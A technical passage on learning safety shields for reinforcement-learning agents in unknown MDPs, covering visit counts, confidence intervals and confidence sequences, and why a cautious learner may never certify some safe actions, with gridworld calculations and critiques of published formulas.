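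The final shield is less cautious about actions the agent has tried only a few times. The learned model is an ordinary MDP with one probability per transition, so it does not record how many visits each estimate is based on. If the agent moved down from a2 three times without a gust, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, a model built from these frequencies would show no danger there. Distinguishing tried from untried actions accounts for the largest gaps in the data, but a reliable final shield would also need intervals for the transition probabilities.

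Tappler and colleagues tested the loop with a learning agent on slippery gridworlds. As the agent explored more, the models improved and the shields prevented many violations. The researchers acknowledge that the agent must commit some violations before it can learn to avoid them. The loop starts without a model or a graph, so a dangerous action and a harmless one look the same until the agent has tried them.

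Later work varied what the learner builds from its data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) uses no explicit MDP. According to Brorholt and colleagues, its method learns a shield with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, and adjusts the safety threshold in a later phase of training. Brorholt and colleagues' own loop returns to an explicit model but assumes a known graph, so its learner can recognise some dangers without first committing a violation.

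### Safety during training

A defender of strict safe exploration can object that a shield gives no safety guarantee during training if the agent sometimes ignores it. The theorem of Galesloot and colleagues covers the actions that the shield allows, but a random draw from all actions can pick one that it blocks. If each step has a 5% chance of a random draw, a 100-step episode has only a 0.6% chance of containing none.

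Exploring beyond the shield can do a lot of damage even when the shield is perfect. At b3 in the grid, the agent can move left or up, and moving up leads into the pit. The shield always forbids moving up, but a random draw still picks this move on 2.5% of visits. An agent that visits b3 fifty times therefore has a probability of about 0.72 of falling in.

The agent also learns nothing from these falls, because the graph already shows where the move leads. Brorholt and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform draw with one that favours states and actions with few data. A draw based only on visit counts would cause more falls at b3, because it would favour moving up, which the agent has rarely done there. A better rule would exclude every action that even an optimistic shield blocks. This would rule out the move up from b3 but still let the agent try the moves up from b1 and b2, where data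 are missing.

Because it may be impossible to avoid all violations when the probabilities are unknown, Brorholt and colleagues aim for few violations rather than none. In most of their environments, the agent with the learned shield had about as many violations during training as the agent with the true-model shield. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, especially in crossroads and gravity.

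These results support using a shield, but they do not measure how ignoring it affects the number of violations during training. That would require comparing training violations between agents that choose from all actions and agents that choose only from allowed ones. Brorholt and colleagues instead compare these two groups by the reward and safety of their final policies.

The guarantee can still hold after training. Once the agent stops making random draws and follows a pessimistic shield with PAC intervals, its allowed actions meet the threshold at the stated confidence wherever the shield does not need its fallback. The intervals must remain valid when the learner's own behaviour determines how many samples each state-action pair gets. The default LUI shield offers no such guarantee, even after training.

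Whether the view is acceptable therefore depends on how much harm a violation does. If a robot only bumps into a padded wall, a few hundred violations may be worth accepting for a much better shield. But a helicopter's first violation ends the training, so none of the arguments about the limit apply.

### Starting optimistic and tightening later

As future work, Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield that encourages exploration, then gradually raising the required safety level. The agent would take most of its risks early and finish with a safer shield.

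Raising the required level is not enough, because an action without data has a best-case risk of almost 0, and an optimistic shield allows it at practically any threshold. To block the actions still untried at the end, the shield also has to switch from best-case to worst-case risk, much as Tappler and colleagues' final shield does.

A well-timed change could prevent many violations. In the grid, the pessimistic shield makes every decision correctly once the learner has 187 samples each of (a1, down) and (a2, down). If the agent always moves down when it is in a2, it falls about 19 times while collecting them. If it instead waits for the optimistic shield to block the move up from b2, it falls more than 200 times.

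If the change comes too early, the learner is trapped again. With only 100 samples of each move, the worst-case risk of going up from b1 is about 0.07, so the pessimistic shield blocks the move and the counts stop growing. A fixed schedule for the whole environment will make the change too early for some pairs and too late for others, because the number of visits a pair needs depends on its true risk. The learner would have to decide for each pair when it has enough data.

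## How many visits make a pair known

In reinforcement learning theory, a pair is known once the learner has tried it often enough to trust its estimate. The number of visits needed depends on what the estimate is for. A shield for absolute safety only requires learning where an action can lead, which may take a few hundred visits. A shield for probabilistic safety also requires learning how likely each outcome is, which can take tens of thousands.

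### Known pairs before shields

The idea of a known pair comes from Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, whose algorithm E³ learns a near-optimal policy in an unknown MDP. A pair becomes known after m visits, where m is suitably large. A later algorithm, R-max, assumes every unknown pair leads to the highest possible reward, so the agent seeks out unknown pairs unless it already behaves almost optimally. Because each pair needs only m visits to become known, the agent can behave badly on only a limited number of steps.

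In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) replace this sharp switch with confidence intervals. At each step, their agent follows the best policy for the most favourable model inside the intervals. An untried pair starts with the highest possible value, which falls as the agent collects data.

Their proof still relies on known pairs. The number of visits that makes a pair known, m, is of the order of |S| / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) plus a logarithmic term, where |S| is the number of states, ε the accepted loss and γ the discount factor. For six states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 6 million, before any constant factor. It is this large because small errors in the transition probabilities add up over a long future.

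R-max encourages the agent to try state-action pairs that lack data, and the visit count is used to prove that this exploration ends. A pessimistic shield blocks such pairs until their visit count is high enough.

### Seeing every possible outcome

For absolute safety, the learner has to find the support of each pair. Suppose it knows p_min, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. The chance that n visits all miss a particular next state is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. A pair has at most 1/p_min next states, because their probabilities sum to 1. With N pairs, there are at most N/p_min transitions to miss, so the chance of missing any of them is at most

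(N / p_min) · (1 − p_min)ⁿ

This step is a union bound, which adds up the chances of the individual errors. To keep the total at or below δ, it is enough to visit each pair n times, where

n ≥ ln(N / (p_min · δ)) / −ln(1 − p_min)

For 1,000 pairs, p_min = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives 283 visits per pair. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) use the same threshold in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. Their method uses simulated runs to estimate the probability of reaching a goal, and it needs the threshold to decide whether a run is stuck in a set of states forever.

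The number of pairs has little effect on the visits needed per pair because it appears inside a logarithm. A million pairs would need 418 visits each. The minimum probability has a much larger effect, as the table shows for 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.01.

| Assumed p_min | Visits per pair |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 132 |
| 0.05 | 283 |
| 0.01 | 1,604 |
| 0.001 | 18,412 |

A shield can be learned from slightly fewer visits because it does not depend on the complete support. It depends only on whether each pair's action can leave a particular set. For a pair in a state of W, that set is W itself, and for a pair in a deleted state, it is the set that remained just before the deletion. An action that can leave the relevant set does so with probability at least p_min on each visit. The learner then has only one possible error per pair to rule out, so the factor 1/p_min disappears from the logarithm. In the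 example, this reduces the number of visits needed to 225.

Assuming too low a p_min only slows learning, but assuming too high a value invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the learner assumes 0.05 and a dangerous transition has probability 0.01. After 283 visits, the learner still has a 6% chance of never having seen it. If each of the 1,000 pairs had one such transition, the learner would miss about 58 of them.

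### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

If the learner knows neither p_min nor the graph, no finite number of visits makes a pair known. For example, a machine with one button could fit either of two models. Pressing the button is always harmless in the first, while each press destroys the machine with probability q in the second. Absolute safety allows the press in the first model and forbids it in the second.

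Suppose a learner certifies the button as safe after a million harmless presses. If q is one in a billion, the second model also produces a million harmless presses with probability 0.999, so the learner would almost certainly certify a dangerous action. Requiring more presses doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of presses, q can be small enough that all of them would probably be harmless.

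The same difficulty affects probabilistic safety over unlimited time. If the agent has to keep pressing the button, its total risk is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, however small q is. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that guarantees for such properties are impossible in general without knowing the graph or a minimum probability.

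A limited lookahead avoids the problem, because a tiny risk per step adds up to a small total over a fixed number of steps. After about 9,000 harmless presses, a learner can conclude with 0.99 confidence that the next 100 presses carry a total risk of at most 0.05.

Engineers can sometimes justify a value for p_min. Ashok and colleagues cite chemical reactions, where bounds on the reaction rates are usually known. For models written in the language of PRISM, a standard verification tool, engineers can read p_min from the program text without building the state space. In a physical environment such as the windy grid, they have to assume a value, which they cannot confirm from data alone.

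If the learner knows how many next states each pair has, it does not need p_min. It can visit a pair until it has seen all of that pair's next states. For (a1, down) in the grid, it must see both a gust and a calm move, which takes about ten visits on average.

Ashok and colleagues compared the two kinds of knowledge on 11 MDPs, with 30 minutes of computation for each. When their algorithm was given the numbers of next states, its interval for the probability of reaching the goal was narrower than 0.01 in every MDP. When it was given only p_min, the interval was narrower than 0.1 in five MDPs and still ran from 0 to 1 in two others.

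### A test based on the data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a test that depends on the observed outcomes. For each observed next state, the learner computes a lower confidence bound on the transition probability. If these bounds sum to more than 1 − p_min, the test treats the support as fully observed, because any unobserved next state would have a probability of at least p_min and the total would exceed 1.

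Suppose that every visit has led to the same next state, p_min is 0.05, and the interval may be wrong with probability 0.001. Half of that error probability is assigned to the lower bound, so after n visits the bound is 0.0005^(1/n). It first exceeds 1 − p_min = 0.95 after 149 visits, and the pair then counts as known.

The test needs many more visits when a pair has several likely next states. If two next states each occur half the time, their lower bounds must sum to more than 0.95. This takes about 4,400 visits, although a third next state, if there were one, would have appeared within the first 149 visits with probability above 0.999.

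Even so, the test suits a shield for probabilistic safety, which needs the intervals anyway. The test adds no further chance of error, because it can fail only if one of the intervals is wrong. A learner that needs only the support does better with a fixed count.

### Estimating the probabilities

For probabilistic safety, the learner can use the same Hoeffding intervals as in the earlier grid calculation. If τ is the accepted chance of error for one interval, the half-width w after n samples, and the number of samples needed for a given half-width, are

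w = √(ln(2/τ) / 2n) and n = ln(2/τ) / 2w²

Dividing a total error chance of δ equally among ψ transitions gives each one τ = δ/ψ. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with δ = 0.01, suppose each pair has two next states. Estimating the transition probabilities to within 0.05 then takes about 2,600 visits per pair, compared with 283 for learning the support alone. Estimating them to within 0.01 takes about 64,500 visits per pair.

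If the graph is unknown, any state could follow any pair, so ψ is |S|²·|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. In the grid, this raises ψ from 15 to 144. The pessimistic shield then needs 261 visits instead of 187 to certify the move up from b1, still assuming the wind blows in a tenth of the samples. The learner must also pass a test for missing next states.

Hoeffding's inequality ignores the fact that frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less than frequencies near one half. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. If k of n samples led to a given next state, its ends are

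lower = B⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1) and upper = B⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)

where B⁻¹(x; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability x. (The lower end is 0 if k = 0, and the upper end is 1 if k = n.) The upper end is the probability at which k or fewer such outcomes would have a chance of only τ/2. In the grid, this interval reduces the 187 visits to about 80. That matters for shields, because the transitions that lead to danger are often rare.

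### Checking the printed formulas

Small differences in these formulas can invalidate the guarantee. In at least one circulating copy of Brorholt and colleagues' paper, the formula for the Hoeffding half-width is missing its square root. With that formula, the half-width for 187 samples in the grid would be 0.015 instead of 0.12, and the interval would miss the true wind probability almost half the time.

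The missing root is probably a slip in the text. Brorholt and colleagues take their estimators from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022), where the formula has the root. They also report that the PAC estimator sometimes failed to become precise enough because it needs more data than the others, which would be surprising if its intervals narrowed in proportion to 1/n.

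The formula of Suilen and colleagues has a different problem. They compute the half-width for the total error chance and then divide it by the number of transitions. A union bound requires dividing the error chance, which widens each interval. Their printed formula narrows the intervals as the model grows, so it does not support their claim that the learned model contains the true one at the stated confidence. Brorholt and colleagues correctly divide the error chance.

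Both papers centre the interval on a smoothed estimate, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency. With Brorholt and colleagues' smoothing, and their rule of dividing the error chance only among uncertain transitions, certifying the move up from b1 takes about 254 visits instead of 187. Smoothing shifts estimates towards equal probabilities. This makes the shield more cautious here, but it would lower the estimated risk of an outcome that occurs more than half the time. The shift shrinks faster than the interval does, so it matters mainly when data are scarce.

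### When the learner keeps looking at the data

The intervals so far are valid when the number of samples is fixed in advance. In the online loop, the number of visits depends on earlier outcomes, because those outcomes affect which actions the agent prefers and which the shield allows. Strehl and Littman warn that samples collected this way may be subtly dependent, but they show that their bounds still hold.

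The outcomes for each pair can be pictured as an endless list written before the learner starts, with each visit revealing the next entry. The learner's behaviour affects how far it reads but not what the list contains. A statement about the first 283 entries therefore holds at its stated confidence no matter when the learner reaches the 283rd. Strehl and Littman's algorithm accordingly uses only the first m visits to each pair.

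For absolute safety, looking again later does no harm. If the first 283 visits revealed the whole support, later visits cannot hide it again.

If a learner computes an interval after every visit and stops as soon as the pair looks safe enough, it stops when the data happen to look favourable. The confidence level for a fixed number of visits then no longer applies. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some transition probabilities and any sufficiently small error chance, both Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals will almost surely miss the true value at some point if the learner keeps recomputing them forever. They also report that most earlier work on model checking from samples reuses the full error chance at each inspection, which invalidates its proofs.

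Brorholt and colleagues split their error probability of 0.1 across the transitions but don't describe splitting it across the updates. After ten updates, the union bound on the total error probability reaches 1, so it gives no joint guarantee for the ten shields.

The simplest fix is to give each inspection its own share of the total error probability. Ashok and colleagues halve the share each time, so the shares never add up to more than the total. But the shares fall so quickly that the intervals may never shrink to zero. Kueffner and colleagues prove that they never do when the same number of samples arrives between inspections. The intervals do shrink to zero if the i-th inspection's share is proportional to 1/i².

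The table shows the Hoeffding half-widths for one transition with a total error chance of 0.001 and an inspection after every 100 visits.

| Visits | No correction | Halved shares | Shares proportional to 1/i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.059 | 0.010 |

With halved shares, the half-width never drops below 0.0588, so a pessimistic shield that used halved shares at regular intervals could fail to reach the true-model shield even if the agent kept visiting every pair forever. Ashok and colleagues avoid this in their convergence theorem by letting the number of simulations between inspections grow.

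A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, are all correct at once, however many visits there are. One construction in Kueffner and colleagues' paper tests each candidate value q for a transition probability with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and predicts each outcome from the earlier ones. Each visit multiplies the capital by the gambler's probability for the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q.

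If q is the true value, the expected capital stays at 1, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/τ is at most τ. The learner can therefore discard q once the capital reaches 1/τ. The values it has not discarded form the interval.

In the grid, the interval from a gambler who starts with no preference among the possible wind probabilities certifies the move up from b1 after about 150 visits. This is fewer than the 187 visits Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single check, even though the learner can now check after every visit. In Kueffner and colleagues' experiments, their tool needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method, partly because it also chose more efficiently which pairs to sample.

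A learner can also intersect each new interval with all the earlier ones, because they all contain the true value if the sequence is correct. A pair's worst-case risk then never rises, so a pair that meets the threshold stays certified.

### Estimates without a finite-sample guarantee

Suilen and colleagues measured the difference between the performance a learned model predicts for a policy and the policy's actual performance. Policies based on MAP estimates were particularly likely to perform worse than predicted. The interval methods were usually cautious.

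The exceptions are possible because linearly updating intervals, the default of Brorholt and colleagues, have no stated confidence. If the data agree with a prior interval from L to U that counts for m observations, k occurrences in n visits change it to

(mL + k) / (m + n) to (mU + k) / (m + n)

The interval's width is therefore proportional to 1/(m + n), while the random error of a frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. After enough visits, the interval is narrower than the error it should cover.

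Suppose the wind probability is 0.1 and the prior covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1 and counts for ten observations. If the learner processes its data in one batch, the upper end of the interval is below the true value in about 19% of cases after 1,000 visits and about 39% after 10,000. With more data, the supposed worst case is therefore more likely to be too favourable.

The error itself still shrinks, typically to about 0.003 after 10,000 visits. An error that small changes the shield's decision only for a pair whose risk is very close to the threshold. Suilen and colleagues rely on this convergence in the limit. They value the method because it can adapt when the environment changes, and such a change would make a Hoeffding guarantee meaningless.

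*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) states that a model learned this way may not contain the true MDP, although the method worked well in experiments. It reports a prior strength of zero. With that setting, the formula shrinks the interval to the observed frequency after the first batch of data, so a pessimistic shield built from it would be no more cautious than one built from a point estimate.

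## Which safe states and actions are never certified

The safe actions that a compliant learner with a pessimistic shield blocks forever depend on its prior knowledge, the kind of safety it aims for, and where it starts.

### What absolute safety requires the learner to know

Suppose a learner has the list of bad states but not the graph. For each pair (s, a), let C(s, a) be the set of candidate successors, the states that the learner has not yet ruled out as outcomes. If the pair has no data, C(s, a) contains every state, including the bad ones. Once the pair is known, C(s, a) equals supp(s, a). At the stated confidence, the learner never rules out a true successor.

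The pessimistic shield comes from the same deletion procedure as W, with candidate sets in place of supports. The states that remain form K, the largest set without bad states in which every state s has an action a with C(s, a) ⊆ K. The shield allows a pair (s, a) exactly when C(s, a) ⊆ K.

This shield equals the true-model shield if and only if every pair that the true-model shield allows is known.

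The condition is necessary. If one of these pairs is unknown, its candidate set contains every state, including a bad one. K contains no bad states, so the pessimistic shield blocks the pair even though the true-model shield allows it.

To see that it is sufficient, suppose that all of these pairs are known. Every state in W has an action whose support lies in W, and because that pair is known, its candidates lie in W too. K is the largest set with this property, so W ⊆ K. Conversely, every state in K has an action whose candidates, and therefore whose true successors, all lie in K. The agent can stay in K forever, so K ⊆ W. Thus W = K, and the pessimistic shield allows every pair that the true-model shield allows. If the true-model shield blocks a pair, some true successor lies outside W. That successor is also a candidate, so the pessimistic shield blocks the pair too.

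This last step uses no data on the blocked pair, so the learner can block an unsafe action without trying it. In the grid, it has to learn only the four sideways moves along the bottom row, so it can reach the true-model shield without entering the top row or falling into the pit.

The same proof works for the weaker criterion that the shields agree in every state the agent can reach from its start. Only the allowed pairs in those states then have to be known. A learner that rules out candidates one at a time can also stop a little earlier, as soon as C(s, a) ⊆ W for every allowed pair, because it doesn't matter which of the remaining candidates are real.

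### Why the certified set never grows

Since the condition asks only for visits to safe pairs, it looks easy to meet. But a compliant learner can visit a pair only after certifying it. If data on one pair carry no information about any other, the learner never certifies anything new. The proof below is a derivation from the definitions above, not a published theorem. It makes three assumptions:

- The learner is compliant and starts in a certified state.
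- Data on a pair shrink only that pair's candidate set.
- The learner never rules out a true successor.

Let Cₜ be the candidate sets and Kₜ the certified set after t steps. The initial candidate sets C₀ can be any size, so the learner may begin with prior knowledge. Suppose the learner has stayed inside K₀ so far.

1. The learner has never acted in a state outside K₀, so the candidate sets of all pairs there are the same as at the start.
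2. Every state s in Kₜ but outside K₀ has an action a with Cₜ(s, a) ⊆ Kₜ. By step 1, C₀(s, a) is the same set, so C₀(s, a) ⊆ Kₜ.
3. Every state s in K₀ has an action a with C₀(s, a) ⊆ K₀. Smaller candidate sets can only enlarge the certified set, so K₀ ⊆ Kₜ and again C₀(s, a) ⊆ Kₜ.
4. Every state in Kₜ therefore had an action whose initial candidates all lie in Kₜ. The learner would have certified the whole of Kₜ at the start, so Kₜ = K₀.
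5. The shield allows the next action only if all its candidates lie in K₀. The true successor is one of them, so the learner stays in K₀ and the argument applies to the next step.

The set of certified pairs doesn't grow either. If the shield blocks a pair in K₀ at the start, that pair has a candidate outside K₀. The learner never tries the pair, so it never rules out this candidate, and K₀ never expands to include it. The shield therefore never changes, and a compliant learner without links between pairs converges to the true-model shield only if it started with that shield.

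Suppose that the grid's graph is unknown and the learner starts with certificates only for the moves between b1 and b2. It never certifies the move from b2 to b3, although that move is harmless and b3 has a safe way back. A better exploration strategy would not help, because the proof does not depend on how the learner chooses among its allowed actions.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* contains the closest published results. It notes that safe exploration from the initial state is impossible without further assumptions. Its Theorem 3 states that repeating a transition whose outcome the learner already knows never enlarges the safe set. The paper's learner can expand the safe set because Lipschitz continuity lets it use the outcome of one state-action pair to learn about similar pairs. With infinite Lipschitz constants, each outcome would reduce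 uncertainty only about its own pair, and the safe set would stop growing.

That paper builds its safe set outwards from an initial set instead of deleting states from the full set, but the same argument applies. The first new state to join would need an action whose candidates are already in the set. That state is unvisited, so its candidates have not changed since the start, and it would have joined then.

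Turchetta and colleagues write that, to explore safely, an algorithm must determine which states are safe without visiting them. This is possible only if the proof's second assumption fails. *Efficient and Safe Exploration* drops this assumption by relying on continuity. Roderick and colleagues' learner relies on analogies instead, and Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover can measure the heights of squares from a distance.

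*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) shows what a learner can achieve with such links. Its learner controls a continuous system with unknown dynamics and, like a compliant learner, executes only policies from its pessimistic safe set. It still completes the maximum safe exploration, up to a tolerance ε, within a bounded time, and it stays safe throughout. The theorem assumes a known initial safe set and a regularity condition on the kernel, which relates the dynamics at different points. Once the learner's uncertainty is small inside the pessimistic set, it is also small near the path an optimistic planner would choose. In the proof above, by contrast, data from inside the certified set never reduce the uncertainty outside it.

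### A known graph and a risk threshold

With a known graph and a threshold shield, the learner knows where each action can lead but not how often. If it has no data on a pair, the true distribution could put almost all its weight on any one successor. The worst-case risk of the pair is then almost exactly that of its most dangerous successor:

r(s, a) ≈ max over s′ ∈ supp(s, a) of r(s′)

The two sides differ slightly because every transition in the graph must have some positive probability, which Brorholt and colleagues set to at least 10⁻⁸. The shield therefore certifies an unvisited pair once all its successors have an acceptable worst-case risk. Until then, it blocks the pair, however rarely the action leads to a successor whose risk is too high.

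This rule can treat two actions with the same true risk very differently. Moving up from b1 has a risk of 0.01. Its only successor is a1, so data from the top row are enough to certify the move without any visits to (b1, up).

Suppose b1 had another action, a shortcut that leads to b3 with probability 0.99 and straight into the pit with probability 0.01. The true-model shield with θ = 0.05 allows the shortcut. But the pit is a possible successor and its risk is always 1, so the shortcut's worst-case risk is almost 1 until the learner tries it. Data from other cells doesn't change that. The learned shield would block the shortcut even if the chance of falling were one in a billion.

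A Clopper-Pearson interval with an error chance of 0.01 would certify the shortcut after 104 visits without a fall. The probability of 104 such visits in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 0.35. On average, a learner would fall about once in 104 visits.

The threshold also changes which state-action pairs the learner has to know. Under absolute safety, it needs no data on unsafe pairs. With the threshold, however, certifying the move up from b1 requires data on moving down from a2, whose risk of 0.1 is above the threshold. The learner knows enough if it knows the allowed pairs and the safest action in every state that the agent can reach by taking an allowed action and then acting as safely as possible. The worst-case risk of each allowed pair then approaches its true risk, and the shield certifies every pair whose true risk is strictly below θ.

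A compliant learner that starts with no data still gets stuck, for a reason that applies to any finite MDP with a known graph, not just the grid. From a state in W, the agent can avoid the bad states with certainty, so the worst-case risk is 0. From a state outside W, every action has a successor that is bad or that the deletion procedure removed in an earlier round. The worst-case model puts almost all the probability on that successor each time, so the agent reaches a bad state with probability almost 1.

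With no data, every worst-case risk is either 0 or almost 1, so unless θ is extremely close to 1, the first pessimistic shield is the same as the shield for absolute safety. A learner that starts in W and obeys this shield stays in W, where the risks are already 0, and collects no data that could lower the risks elsewhere. An engineer who accepts a risk of 5% therefore gets the shield for zero risk, however long the learner runs.

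### How a fallback can break the deadlock

The fallback rule allows the safest available actions in states where no action meets the threshold. It never applies in W, where some action always has zero risk. Outside W, before there are any data, every action has a worst-case risk of almost 1, so the rule allows practically all of them. Whether the fallback helps a compliant learner can therefore depend on where the learner starts.

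If every episode in the grid began in a1 instead of b1, the fallback would allow the move down from a1, and the move down from a2 whenever a gust carried the agent there. Suppose that the agent always takes these moves in the top row, that the wind blows in exactly a tenth of them, and that the Hoeffding intervals are unchanged. After about 700 episodes, the agent has moved down from a1 about 700 times and from a2 about 70 times. The product of the two upper bounds is then below 0.05, and the shield certifies the moves down from a1 and up from b1 together. By then, the agent has fallen into the pit about seven times.

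A learner that starts in the completely safe cell b1 never learns any of this, so it ends up with a worse shield than a learner that starts in danger and falls a few times.

Even then, the learned shield still makes one wrong decision, which is to block the move left in a2. With the κ of 0.01 that Brorholt and colleagues use, the true-model fallback allows this move as well as the move down, because their risks of 0.109 and 0.1 differ by less than 0.01. The learned shield has no data on moving left, and it never gets any because the agent keeps moving down.

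The opportunity that a fallback creates also disappears as the learner gains data. After one or two updates, all of Brorholt and colleagues' shields except the one with PAC intervals used the threshold most of the time in every environment but aircraft. From then on, a compliant learner can miss better routes, as in the example with the northern and southern routes.

### What stays uncertified

The pairs that a cautious learner never certifies, although the true-model shield allows them, fall into four groups. (For a bound on total risk, the designer must first decide which of the many saturated shields described by Heck and colleagues is the target.)

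The learner does not certify safe regions that lie behind unsafe ones, such as the sheltered room behind a1. Under absolute safety, the missing certificates there would matter only if an engineer later started the agent inside the room. The learner could certify the moves there if some of its episodes also started in the room, or if a simulator supplied the data.

The loss is greater when a region lies behind a safe pair the learner cannot certify, as b3 lies behind the move from b2. If the reward is in b3, the learner never collects it. The remedy is to assume something that links pairs, such as smoothness or analogies. The closure theorem of Turchetta and colleagues then gives the limit of what the learner can certify.

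Roderick and colleagues use the term "safe islands" for safe states from which the agent has no safe return, and they leave these states out of their target. A shield without a return test may certify an island, but an agent that enters it can no longer collect data anywhere else. If an MDP has two islands and the agent enters one, it never learns about the other.

When a system cannot turn back, moving ahead to explore can be dangerous. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) describes a pendulum that can no longer avoid a collision by the time it is close enough to detect an obstacle. The paper adds that full exploration is impossible for nonlinear systems in general, because a controller may be unable to steer the system to the edge of the pessimistic set.

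The usual remedy is to assume that the agent can travel between any two states in the safe region without leaving it. This is weaker than the ergodicity assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel reject, because it does not cover unsafe states. Resetting the agent between episodes also solves the problem, if somebody can bring it back.

**Pairs with a rare bad successor** include the shortcut. They count as safe only under a risk threshold, since absolute safety forbids them. A lower bound on the transition probabilities hardly helps, because almost all the remaining probability could still be on the pit. The learner needs an upper bound on the probability of the bad outcome. In the grid, it would be enough to know that the wind never blows more than a fifth of the time. The move up from b1 would then have a worst-case risk of at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the shield would certify it before the learner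 had any data. Without an upper bound, the learner needs records, a simulator, a similar pair to learn from, or permission to try blocked actions.

Shinde and colleagues classify a state by comparing the confidence interval for its safety value with a limit that the value must not exceed. If the upper bound is at or below the limit, the state is safe with high probability. If the lower bound is at or above the limit, they treat the state as unsafe. If the limit lies between the bounds, more information may still show that the state is safe. A state whose true value equals the limit can stay in this third case forever, because the interval keeps shrinking around the limit.

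For a threshold shield, a pessimistic learner keeps blocking a state-action pair whose risk is exactly θ, and an optimistic learner keeps allowing it. An estimate without an interval keeps crossing the threshold, so a shield based on it may never settle. If θ were 0.1 instead of 0.05, three pairs in the grid would have a risk of exactly θ: (a1, right), (a2, down) and (b2, up).

The remedy is to assume a positive margin, meaning that no pair has a risk of exactly θ. This is a mild assumption, because a finite MDP has only finitely many pairs and a slight change to the threshold would make it differ from all their risks. But the learner can't tell the size of the margin in advance. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* avoids this problem by setting a weaker goal. Its learner knows the safety constraint only to an accuracy of ε, so the paper guarantees exploration only of states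 that satisfy the constraint with a margin of ε.

Absolute safety is an extreme case of the same problem. The allowed state-action pairs all have a risk of exactly 0, which is also the threshold, so an interval that only shrinks towards 0 can't certify them. Knowing the graph or a minimum transition probability provides the margin needed to certify them. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.05, an action can't have a 0.001 chance of leaving the safe set.

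### When the learner visits everything it needs

Suppose that the learner needs data on a certain set of pairs. Two conditions together guarantee that it visits each of them infinitely often with probability 1:

- Every state that contains a needed pair recurs, so the learner returns to it infinitely often with probability 1.
- Whenever the learner is in such a state, it takes each needed action with a probability of at least some fixed c > 0, whatever happened before.

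The chance of missing a needed action on n visits in a row is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. If the intervals are valid for repeated checks and shrink to zero width, the shield eventually makes the right decision on every pair with a positive margin.

The second condition is stronger than necessary, because the probability may fall over time if it does not fall too fast. Suppose that from the second visit onwards, the learner takes the action with probability 1/j on its j-th visit to the state. The chance that it has still not taken the action after n visits is

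(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) ⋯ (1 − 1/n) = 1/n

which tends to zero. With 1/j² in place of 1/j, the product tends to 1/2, so half of all learners would never try the action at all.

A compliant learner with a pessimistic shield violates the second condition on every pair that the shield blocks, because it takes those actions with probability zero. With an optimistic shield, it can satisfy the condition on every pair that the true-model shield allows, if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Random steps outside the shield satisfy the condition on blocked pairs too.

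Resets can make states recur. Suppose some sequence of k needed actions leads from the start to a state, and every transition on the way has probability at least p_min. Then each episode that is long enough reaches the state with probability at least (c · p_min)ᵏ, so over infinitely many episodes the learner visits it infinitely often.

Without resets, the learner needs an end component, which is a set of states and some of their actions, where those actions can take it from any state to any other but never out of the set. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies learning in end components. The learner knows the graph and a minimum transition probability, and tries to maximize its average reward over an endless run.

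Their Lemma 7 states that a learner that picks uniformly among the actions of an end component eventually estimates all the transition probabilities there, to any chosen accuracy and confidence. The number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, suppose that in a row of states, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. To get from the first state to the tenth, a random agent needs nine consecutive forward moves, which takes 1,022 steps on average. Getting to the thirtieth takes about a billion steps.

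Křetínský and colleagues note that if safety is the only constraint, an algorithm can first compute the safe actions from the graph and then let an ordinary learner explore among them. For other requirements, it has to combine the two steps. In one of their examples, two acceptable parts of an MDP are connected by a state that the agent may visit only finitely often. The agent must eventually stay in one part, so it can compare the two for only a limited time, and no strategy can guarantee a near-optimal reward with probability 1.

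Even inside a single end component, the guarantee depends on whether learning ever stops. A learner that explores for a fixed number of steps and then follows its best policy gets close to the best average reward only with high probability, because its data may have been misleading. Křetínský and colleagues also construct a learner that alternates forever between exploring and following its current best policy. Its exploration phases get longer, but the phases between them are long enough to make up for the lost reward, so it achieves the best average reward with probability 1.

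### When safe actions do not produce the data

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) shows that a learner that can move freely around its safe region may still be unable to get the data it needs. A scheduler divides one processor's time among several tasks, each of which keeps producing new jobs with deadlines. Jobs of hard tasks must never miss a deadline, while a missed deadline for a soft task only incurs a penalty. The scheduler is given the possible running times and arrival intervals but not their probabilities.

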